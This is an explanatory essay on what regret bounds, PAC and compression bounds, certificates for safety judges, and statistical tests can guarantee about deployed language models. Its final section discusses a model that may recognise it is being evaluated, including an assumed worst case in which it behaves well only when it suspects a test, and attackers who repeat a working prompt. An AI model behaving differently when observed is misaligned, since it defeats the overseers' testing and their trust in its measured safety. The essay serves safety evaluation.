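# What regret bounds and other learning-theoretic guarantees can and cannot say about the safety of deployed AI

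## What a learning-theoretic guarantee states

Learning theory is the mathematical study of *learners*, programs that take in observations, output predictions or actions, and improve with data. Its theorems put limits on how badly a learner can do. One of its two main frameworks goes back to 1984, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formalized the question of how many examples a program needs before it rarely makes errors on new ones. The other grew out of game theory and statistics in the 1950s and deals with repeated decisions in a world that may be unpredictable or even hostile.

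People concerned with AI safety have reason to want learning-theoretic guarantees, because these cover every case that meets their assumptions, not just the cases somebody tested. How useful a guarantee is for a deployed model depends on what it bounds and what it assumes.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. A *loss* is a number that scores a single action or prediction, usually on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, uses *rewards*, which are losses with the sign reversed. A *hypothesis class* is the set of models or policies that the learner can choose from, or that a theorem compares the learner to.

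### Regret

*Regret* is the total reward a learner loses over a period compared with a stated reference policy. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines it in terms of losses, as the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the reference's total loss over the same rounds. Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero, though the total may keep growing forever.

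The standard example is a method called exponential weights. Take N policies and T rounds, and give every policy a starting weight of 1. In each round the learner picks one policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. Then the losses of all N policies for that round become visible, and the learner multiplies each policy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the regret against the best of the N policies is at most

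√(T ln N / 2).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) for a forecaster who takes a weighted average of the predictions of N experts. Orabona shows how the result becomes a bound on expected loss when the learner has to pick a single policy each round and does so at random. The pick must be random because an opponent who could foresee each choice would give it a loss of 1 and every other policy a loss of 0, which forces a regret of T/2 even with only two policies.

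The proof tracks the total weight of all the policies. This total is never less than the weight of the best policy, so if the best policy loses little, the total stays large. The learner has a high expected loss only in rounds where much of the weight is on policies that do badly, and in those rounds the total shrinks. Together, these two facts bound the regret by ln N / η + ηT / 8, and the value of η above makes the two terms equal.

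With N = 1,000 policies and T = 1,000,000 rounds, η is about 0.0074, so a policy that incurs the maximum loss of 1 in a round keeps 99.3% of its weight. Each of the two terms in the bound is about 929, so the total loss is at most about 1,860 more than that of the best policy, or 0.2% per round. Over only 10,000 rounds, with η tuned to that horizon, the bound is 186, or 1.9% per round. Increasing the number of policies from a thousand to a million raises the bound over a million rounds only from 1,860 to about 2,630.

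If a loss of 1 means one email in the wrong folder, this is a very good result. It needs no statistical model of the email and holds for any sequence of losses, including one that an opponent designs.

If a loss of 1 stands for a death, the same bound allows up to 1,860 more deaths than the best policy would have caused, and this number grows with the length of the run. The bound could rule out even one additional death only if T were below 2 / ln N, which is 0.29 rounds for a thousand policies.

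A sharper theorem still allows mistakes. Suppose we know in advance that one of the thousand policies never errs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a learner designed with this knowledge can keep its regret below ln N, here about 6.9, however long it runs. They also give a simpler method for yes-or-no predictions, which is to follow the majority of the policies that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake by the learner then eliminates at least half of the remaining policies, so with a thousand policies it makes at most nine mistakes. That is very few for a spam filter, but the argument limits mistakes only through the policies they eliminate, so it does not rule out the first one.

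Bounds of this kind suit a *low-stakes setting*, a deployment in which a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise notes in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that, for models that keep training during use, the regret bound concerns the average case and single errors can still occur.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds out what every policy would have lost in every round, including the 999 it did not follow. In a foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter whose users report mistakes only on mail that reaches the inbox, so the filter gets no correction for the good messages it threw away. An assistant that acts in the world is usually in a similar position, since it observes the results of what it did and has to guess the results of what it didn't do. Other theorems cover such partial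 feedback, with different rates.

### The PAC guarantee

A *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") applies to a learner that chooses a model using a batch of examples and then faces new ones. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 minus δ over the random draw of the batch, the model's error on new data from the same source is below a stated bound.

The simplest theorem concerns a finite hypothesis class. Fix a class H of |H| models before looking at the data, score them with losses between 0 and 1, and draw m examples independently from a single probability distribution. Then, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning*, with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class has a true error within

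√(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m)

of its error on the sample. The proof has two steps. For one model, chosen in advance, the chance that sample error and true error differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), by a standard inequality about averages of independent draws. The chance that this happens to at least one of the |H| models is at most |H| times as large. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

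For a thousand models, the guarantee requires about 61,000 examples to ensure, with 99% confidence, that every model's error on the sample is within one percentage point of its true error. Because this holds for all the models at once, the learner can pick the one with the lowest sample error and still rely on that figure to within one point.

The 99% refers to the random draw of the sample. If a hundred teams each collected their own 61,000 examples, on average one might get an unrepresentative batch and a misleading estimate. The figure is not the chance that the model answers a given user correctly. The error is an average over the whole distribution, so the guarantee is the same whether a model with a true error of 1% fails on 1% of everyone's requests or on every request from a group of users who send 1% of the total. The guarantee does not cover inputs that someone finds by searching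 for failures, because those inputs are not drawn from the distribution.

The size of the class matters here too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a model with d parameters, each stored in 64 bits, belongs to a finite class of at most 2^(64d) models. For a billion parameters and a tolerance of one percentage point, their formula requires about 1.3 × 10^15 independent examples. With far fewer, the bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but no better than what one knows without it, such as that the error rate is at most 100%. Compression bounds are tighter because they favor models with a short description.

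### Realizability, stationarity and traps

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment, or the policy to be imitated, is in the hypothesis class. In classification, it means that some model in the class makes no errors, which allows much stronger guarantees. In the example with a thousand models, 1,152 examples are then enough to conclude with 99% confidence that any model that makes no mistakes on them has a true error of at most 1%. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing any data (its *prior weight*) and revises these probabilities as the data come in. For such a learner, realizability means that the truth has a prior weight above zero.

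Without realizability, the finite-class theorem still holds, but it guarantees only a model nearly as good as the best in the class, which may be bad. If each of the thousand models has an error of 30%, a learner with an error of 31% satisfies the guarantee. Regret has the same limitation, since it measures the distance to a reference but not the quality of that reference. Some more recent work gives bounds for misspecified learners, for which no hypothesis matches the world.

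The "no free lunch" theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David rules out a learner that works on every task without a hypothesis class. For any learner that answers yes-or-no questions, and any sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of at least one in eight. This is because the answers for inputs outside the sample could be anything, so whatever the learner guesses, some possible set of answers contradicts it. Every useful guarantee therefore rests on an assumption about the world, and most theorems make that assumption through the choice of hypothesis class.

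*Stationarity* is the assumption that the process producing the data does not change over time. The PAC theorem requires it because new examples must come from the same distribution as the sample. When they do not, there is a *distribution shift*, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. The exponential-weights theorem does not require stationarity, but if the world changes, the best single policy in hindsight may be a poor standard because it has to be the same policy in every round.

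The most important assumption for safety is about *traps*, which are states from which a learner can never recover the value it has lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a small example to show why learning from scratch fails when there are traps. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action b moves the learner into a state where all rewards are 0 forever. A second world is identical except that the two actions are swapped.

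Before its first action, the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so the probability p that it begins with a is the same in both. Over T rounds, its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T in the world where b is fatal and at least pT in the world where a is fatal. These two bounds add up to T, so in at least one of the worlds the expected regret is at least T/2. More computing power or a better algorithm would not lower this bound, because the learner can find out which action is fatal only by trying one, and either could be the fatal one.

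This result is consistent with the exponential-weights theorem, which guarantees low regret against any opponent, because the two measure regret differently. Suppose the learner chooses the fatal action in round one. The exponential-weights theorem compares the learner with the harmless policy round by round, in the situation that actually arose. In round one the learner loses 1 more than the harmless policy. From then on both are in the dead state, where every action loses 1, so the regret after a million rounds is still 1. Kosoy compares the learner with an optimal policy followed from the start, which gives the same history a regret of a million. A small regret bound of the round-by-round kind can therefore hold even when the learner loses everything.

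According to Kosoy, theorists have mostly avoided the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or treat earlier disasters as given when they score the next. Many learners with such guarantees explore by occasionally taking random actions, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. A learner that acts at random in 1% of rounds and has two actions, one of them fatal, will last about 200 rounds on average. Such exploration is harmless in a video game, but Kosoy gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as examples where it is unacceptable if a simulation cannot replace the real task. To avoid traps, the learner needs knowledge from another source, such as a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy to whom it can hand a decision.

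### How large pretrained models differ from the learners in the theorems

A large language model begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During *pretraining*, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a simple update rule changes the parameters over millions of steps to make the network better at predicting text. Developers then tune the model to follow human preferences, often with reinforcement learning. At this stage the data are no longer a fixed sample, because the model's behaviour determines which data it receives next. AISI notes that developers control only a few settings of the process, such as the architecture, the learning rate and the order of the data, and that no concise theory predicts the result.

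After release, a model's weights mostly stay fixed until the next version. For this reason alone, the exponential-weights theorem does not apply to the model, because the theorem concerns a procedure that updates after every round. A model with fixed weights is closer to a single policy. If it does worse than the best available alternative by 0.01 per round, and users and tasks stay the same, its regret grows steadily and reaches 10,000 after a million rounds.

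The PAC theorem fits a frozen model better, but the model's users and tasks change as people bring new requests and developers connect it to new tools. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) examines agents that learn safe behaviour by imitating a trusted teacher, and finds that safety can fail on new tasks no matter how well the agent meets the requirements on its training tasks.

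We also cannot safely assume that there are no traps. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents with access to terminals, file systems and outside networks. In one of its examples, an assistant that emails contracts to a supplier might accidentally include confidential files from the employee's computer, and nobody could undo that disclosure.

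### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

A theorem may bound a total, an average or a probability, and only some of these bounds limit the damage from a single decision. If it bounds a probability, it also needs to specify clearly what the probability is taken over.

A regret bound compares the learner's performance with that of a reference, which could be the best of N fixed policies, an optimal policy in charge from the start, or a human mentor. If the reference is poor, a learner can match it perfectly and still perform poorly.

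A learning-theoretic guarantee depends on its assumptions, and these need even more scrutiny when a computer has checked the proof, because the check removes most of the doubt about everything else. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) proves sublinear regret for agents that revise themselves, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has verified the reasoning. The proof does not show that its assumptions hold in any particular application, so whoever deploys the agent has to establish that.

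"Regret grows like √T" gives a rate but omits the constant factor, which can be very large for a realistic system. Suppose someone applied exponential weights to every possible setting of a billion 64-bit parameters, ignoring that no computer could store the weights. Over a million rounds, the regret bound would be about 149 million, although the learner could lose at most one million. The bound would fall below the largest possible loss only after about 22 billion rounds.

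## Generalization bounds for pretrained language models

A generalization bound limits the *generalization gap*, which is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The finite-class theorem gives such a bound, but it needs far too many examples for a large network because it treats every possible setting of the parameters alike. Trained models often compress to far fewer bits than their raw size, and compression bounds use this to guarantee a smaller gap for models that can be reproduced from a smaller file.

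### From a short file to a bound

The proof of the finite-class theorem splits the failure probability δ equally among the models, so each of them gets a share of δ/|H|. The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose we give each model h a prior weight P(h) before looking at the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and let its share be δ × P(h). Solving for the gap as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's expected loss exceeds its average loss on the sample by at most

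Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of examples and Δ is the width of the range in which the loss can fall. Bounds that combine a PAC guarantee with a prior in this way belong to the PAC-Bayes family.

The usual prior for language models favors short programs. It gives a model h the weight P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs h. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. K can't be computed in general, but any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit on K. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 × C, plus a tiny amount for recording the file's length. The bound holds even if the prior is wrong about which models are good, though it is loose if the best model needs a long file.

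The loss needs some repair before the formula applies. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing uniformly among V tokens costs log2 V bits per token. A model that gave the actual token a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, so Δ would be infinite too. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this with *prediction smoothing*: they mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution that gets a small weight α. The width is then

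Δ = log2(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

A larger α narrows the range but worsens the predictions, so there is a best value in between.

The formula also assumes independent examples, but neighboring tokens depend on each other. The same paper therefore counted each document as a single example, which wastes most of the data. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token instead. At each position in the text, it takes the model's loss and subtracts the average loss the model would incur if the source drew the next token again after the same preceding text. Given that preceding text, the difference is zero on average, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. A running total of such differences is a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how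 far a martingale can drift, and the limit has the same form as for independent draws, so the formula holds with m equal to the number of tokens.

### From GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters

The document-level bound was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, and it required drastic compression. Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, in which only a small set of numbers could change and a random seed determined everything else. For the version with 124 million parameters, they proved that the loss was at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and that the model's top guess for the next token was wrong at most 96.41% of the time. An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size had a loss of only 4.35 bits on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than random guessing. The bound was therefore informative only for the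 compressed model, which often wrote ungrammatical text and was too poor for practical use.

Much milder compression is enough when each token counts as an example. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, which write fluent text. They used the published models with each weight rounded to 2 bits and measured their loss on a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing.

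We can reproduce the main part of the larger model's bound by hand. Seventy billion weights at 2 bits each take 1.4 × 10^11 bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 9.7 × 10^10. Dividing by 2m, which is 2.4 × 10^12, gives 0.040, whose square root is 0.20. The term for δ is too small to matter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, Δ is log2(288,001), or 18.1 bits. The bound therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.20 × 18.1, or about 3.6 bits per token.

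The same arithmetic explains why the smaller model has the better bound. For top-guess error, where Δ is 1, the complexity term is about 20 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The reported bounds are 58.26% and 47.50%, respectively, so the larger model seems to make somewhat fewer errors on the data, but its larger complexity term more than offsets this.

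### Tighter bounds for larger models

That penalty for size is at odds with experience, since larger models usually predict new text better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained with the best split of a fixed computing budget between parameters and data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. It replaces Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. The complexity per token, c, is the compressed size times 0.69, divided by the number of tokens. The largest term in the older bound grows with √c, while in the new bound it is c × ln V. Since c is well below 1, this is a big improvement.

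In the paper's worked example, with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). A bound becomes vacuous only at about 11 nats. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, c is 0.081. If that model's loss varies about as much as the paper's measurements on smaller models suggest, the new formula gives a gap of roughly 1.9 bits instead of 3.6.

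Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, at 4 bits per weight. The bound improved as the models grew. With fixed numbers of tokens per parameter and bits per weight, c stays constant, but the loss varies less in larger models and rounding the weights does less damage. They also estimated that the information in a model grows only with about the square root of its parameter count, which would make c shrink as models grow. They did not produce an actual compressed file, so this estimate could not support a rigorous bound.

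*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) supplied a valid code, which records how to train the model again instead of compressing the finished weights. The model to be compressed is called the student, and a second model, the teacher, learns from real text. At each step the student generates candidate batches of training text from a known random seed. A selection rule then accepts one candidate so that the accepted text has the same distribution as text from the teacher. The student trains on that text, and the code stores only the accepted candidate's index. Anyone with the seed, the starting weights and the list of indices can repeat the training and get the same student without access to the teacher.

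Storing each number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how much their predictions differ. When their predictions agree, a step adds almost no bits to the code. The length of the code therefore depends on how much the student has learned, not on its parameter count or the randomness of the text.

For compute-optimal models, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. The resulting bounds are better than those from a hypothetical 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy, and they tighten with scale for models of up to a billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues guarantee a generalization gap of at most 0.26 nats per character for a model with 247 million parameters, on text split into single characters with 96 possible symbols. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.6 nats per character. The guarantee covers only the student, so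 it would not apply if a developer deployed the teacher. Finding the accepted candidates would also take far too long in practice. The bound still holds because it requires only that the short code exists, and the code's length can be calculated without producing it.

### What the bounds explain

The best argument for this work is that it can show that a trained model has done more than memorize its data, which older theory could not. Neural networks can fit random labels, so a bound based only on what a network *could* represent has to allow for complete memorization. Compression bounds depend on the model that training actually produced. If that model predicts its training text well and fits in a file much smaller than the text, it cannot have only stored the text.

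The experiments support this reading. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds for their GPT-2 models got worse, and the bound on the error rate of the top guess became vacuous. In their token-level work, they compared GPT-2 with tables that predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best table had a bound of 10.5 bits, and a table using four tokens of context was so large that its bound rose to 22.4. GPT-2's bound was 7.6, so the model must encode regularities that take far less space than the counts.

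Qiu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but the complexity term rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. They also found that larger models need shorter codes to reach the same loss, which is good evidence that large models generalize because they find compact descriptions of text. The bounds are still pessimistic. They allow a gap of 2 or 3 bits, while the gap that developers observe in models trained for about one pass is very small.

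### What the bounds leave out

All of these results bound next-token loss, which measures how well a model predicts text rather than how well it behaves. If the data contain instructions for a crime, a model reduces its loss by predicting them accurately. Lotfi and colleagues found that the versions of LLaMA2 tuned for dialogue had worse bounds than the originals, because the tuning made them poorer predictors of ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of a model's output might be more relevant.

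The token-level theorem also doesn't cover a new user's prompt. It takes the preceding texts in the dataset as given and applies only to how the model would do if the source drew the next token again, whereas a new prompt is a different preceding text. Lotfi and colleagues state this limit and reply that the task still requires generalization, because many different tokens can plausibly follow most passages. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. The quantity is therefore a good indicator of general ability, but a correlation across a few models doesn't guarantee anything about a particular prompt. The document-level bound does cover new documents from the same source, but it is much weaker.

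Smoothing creates another mismatch. With α = 0.1, the bound on the loss in bits is for a model that picks a token completely at random one time in ten. A reply of 100 tokens would contain about ten random ones. Developers deploy the unsmoothed model, whose worst losses the theorem doesn't limit. (The bound on the top guess needs no smoothing, because that loss is never more than 1.)

A more basic obstacle to guaranteeing that harm is rare is the amount of data the bound requires. Suppose someone had labeled data for a loss that is 1 when the model takes a harmful action and 0 otherwise. For 70 billion parameters at 2 bits each and 1.2 trillion examples, the complexity term is 0.20, as computed above. Even if the model took no harmful action in these examples, the bound would only guarantee a harm rate below 20%. Reducing the term to one in a million would require about 5 × 10^22 examples,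 40 billion times as many.

The inequality from Finzi and colleagues gives a tighter bound here, because a loss that is always 0 doesn't vary. It would guarantee a rate of at most about 8%. Guaranteeing one in a million would take about 10^17 examples, 80,000 times as many as the dataset contains, which is a large improvement but still infeasible. A bound from a test on held-out data has no complexity term, because the model is fixed before the test begins.

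A model with a good average loss can still have this problem. If the smoothed model does as badly as possible on one token in a million, its average loss rises by 0.00002 bits. The guaranteed gap of 3.6 bits is about 200,000 times larger.

### Certificates for language-model judges

The bounds are more relevant to safety when the model is a safety filter. Developers increasingly use language models as *judges* that label another model's output safe or unsafe, so that a system can block the unsafe outputs. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) computes certificates for such judges. The loss is 1 when the judge's label is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the certificates bound the error rate itself.

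One approach keeps the complexity term small by hardly changing the model. It freezes an existing judge model with up to 8 billion parameters and adapts it to a new set of safety rules by training a very small add-on. Since the frozen part was fixed before the sample was drawn, it belongs to the prior, and only the add-on adds bits to the complexity term. In the most extreme case, for a model with 32 layers, the add-on consists of one 2-bit number per layer and a 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits.

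With 80 bits, the formula from the start of this section gives a complexity term of about 0.20 for 792 examples and 0.01 for 300,567. (The paper's own inequality is slightly sharper.) The results fit this pattern. On BeaverTails, a dataset with 300,567 training examples, the best certificate bounds the judge's error rate at 16.9% with 95% confidence, and its error on test data was 16.2%. On Egida, a collection of jailbreak attempts with 792 training examples, the best certificate was 36.0%, while that judge's test error was 15.8%. LoRA, the standard way of training such add-ons, gave lower test errors, about 14% on BeaverTails. But its add-ons there took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and all its certificates were vacuous.

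A certified error bound of 16.9% is tight, but it isn't a strong safety guarantee, because it allows about one wrong label in six and doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harm. If 1% of a system's responses were harmful, a judge that approved everything would miss all of them and still have an error rate of only 1%. Errors are also measured against the dataset's labels, which for Egida are majority votes of five annotators.

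The certificate also requires that the frozen judge's training data exclude the certification examples. Otherwise, the bound can't count the judge as zero bits. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap for their datasets. The LLaMA2 bounds don't need this condition because they count the bits used to encode every weight in the model.

For a deployed system, the most important limitation is that the certificate doesn't cover changes in what the judge reads. Lamb and colleagues define the error rate for one particular stream of prompts and responses, and they say that a new generator, system prompt, sampling method or mix of prompts requires a new certificate. The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, so the 16.9% figure applies only to judging that model's responses. Egida mixes responses from ten models, and its certificate doesn't carry over to any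 one of them. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, the judge could be wrong about every response from one model and still have an overall error rate of 36%.

If the traffic changes by a small, known amount, the bound rises by a limited amount. Suppose 90% of the traffic stays the same and 10% is new. In the worst case, the judge mislabels all of the new traffic, and the bound rises from 16.9% to 0.9 × 16.9% + 10%, or about 25%. When a developer replaces the generator, however, the responses may all be new, in which case the bound no longer guarantees anything.

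Computing a new certificate takes only one pass of the judge over a new sample. Labeling the sample is harder, because the labels must be correct for the new model's outputs, including harmful ones that annotators may not recognize. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who adapts to the judge. It no longer applies when a developer trains a model to get good verdicts from the judge, since every update changes the generator. Reward models have the same problem.

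## Statistical tests and calibration of deployed models

A developer can also run the finished model on fresh inputs and count the failures, regardless of the model's size or training. To guarantee a harm rate below one in a million, such a test needs about three million examples without a failure, compared with the 10^17 examples that a compression bound needs for a model with 70 billion parameters.

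### Counting clean trials

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the source that the model will face in use. The chance that the model passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is above 3/n, that chance is below e^(−3), or about 5%. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. A single failure in the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

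Ten thousand clean trials are thus consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests could have 300,000 failures. Certifying a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean trials, and even that rate would produce one failure per billion requests on average. Bringing the chance of any failure in a billion requests below 1% would take about 300 billion clean trials. Such testing suits low-stakes settings, but to make even one failure unlikely, the test has to be much larger than the deployment.

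The bound also requires the developer to settle on a final model before the test. If a developer tests 20 unsafe versions of a model, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 versions, which raises the bound only from 3/n to 6/n. No correction of this kind helps if the developer trains the model on the test inputs and then tests it on them again.

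Independence is harder to arrange for agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. If 10,000 steps without a failure come from 100 tasks, and the steps within a task tend to go right or wrong together, the safe choice is n = 100, which gives a bound of 3%. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) list estimating bounds from such dependent records as an open problem.

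### Conformal prediction and risk control

Developers can also use a sample to set how cautious a system should be. *Conformal prediction* turns any model's guesses into sets of answers that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The developer collects a *calibration set* of n questions with known answers and picks a score that is high when an answer fits the model's predictions badly. The developer then sorts the scores of the n correct answers from low to high and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the tolerated error rate. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold, and this set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

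The proof requires only *exchangeability*, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from a stationary source satisfy it. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 999 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest calibration score, and the new score is among the lowest 900 of 1,000 with probability 90%.

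The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be large. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the rule selects a position beyond the end of the list, so the system has to return every possible answer. Useful sets at an error rate of one in a million therefore require at least 999,999 calibration examples.

*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Take a filter that blocks responses whose danger score is above a cutoff, with a loss of 1 for each harmful response that gets through. The developer chooses the highest cutoff at which

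(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new response is then at most α. The added 1 counts the new response as if it had the worst possible loss. With 9,999 calibration responses, the filter may let through at most nine harmful ones if α = 0.1%, and none if α = 0.01%.

This last figure is a third of the 0.03% that 10,000 clean trials guarantee, because it is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and a particular set can give a worse result than the average. For prediction sets with a 90% target, the coverage from a given calibration set typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point if the set has 999 examples and about three points if it has 99.

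### Factual claims in chatbot answers

A chatbot can't reply with a list of every candidate answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into separate claims and delete those with confidence scores below a cutoff. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are true. Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the third and fifth are false. The cutoff must be just above 0.7, which also removes the true claim at 0.6. They then apply the quantile rule to these cutoffs to choose one for all future answers.

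In tests on biographies, general knowledge and mathematics, the method guaranteed with 80% to 90% probability that an answer contained no false claim, and it kept most of the original content. The amount of content kept matters as much as the guarantee, since an answer with every claim deleted counts as correct.

Deleting claims one by one works badly for reasoning, where a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires that the remaining steps also support each other. It builds a graph showing which claims follow from which and applies the conformal rule to connected parts of it. On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% factuality under this stricter definition and kept at least 80% of the claims.

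Like a PAC guarantee, these guarantees apply to averages. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that factuality for one user or subject may differ significantly from the target, and that the guarantee may fail if the inputs change drastically. Developers can calibrate separately for a subject such as medicine, but they need a new calibration set for each group they want to protect and must know the groups in advance.

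### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Counting harmful responses does not distinguish a response that was nearly harmful from one that was not close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test input by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to that input shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets one harmless response may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand.

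The method estimates how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probabilities in a larger deployment.

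Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of 1%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 will have one of 10%. A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no dangerous responses.

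Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

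Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They were also fairly accurate on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of five percentage points.

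This is good evidence that small tests contain more information than a count of failures, but the forecast is weaker than a guarantee because nothing in the data shows that the line stays straight. If a model misbehaves only in response to a phrase that appears in one query in a million, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries will probably show no sign of it. The experiments extrapolated by at most a few orders of magnitude, and forecasting for a billion requests would require several more.

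### Adversaries and models that recognize tests

All of these methods assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues leave distribution shift to later work, and their simulated attackers do not adapt to the model. A real attacker can find a promising prompt and repeat it. If the prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on each attempt, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30,000 attempts. This is the clean-trials calculation applied to the attacker's chance of success.

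Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The calibration examples then differ from real ones in a way that the model can detect and that may affect its behavior.

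As a worst case, suppose a model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test. If it considered this in 9,600 of 10,000 clean trials, only the other 400 are evidence of how it behaves at other times. The bound on its failure rate at those times is 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times weaker than the bound from all 10,000 trials and would allow 7.5 million failures in a billion uses. Even this bound holds only if the 400 trials resemble real use.

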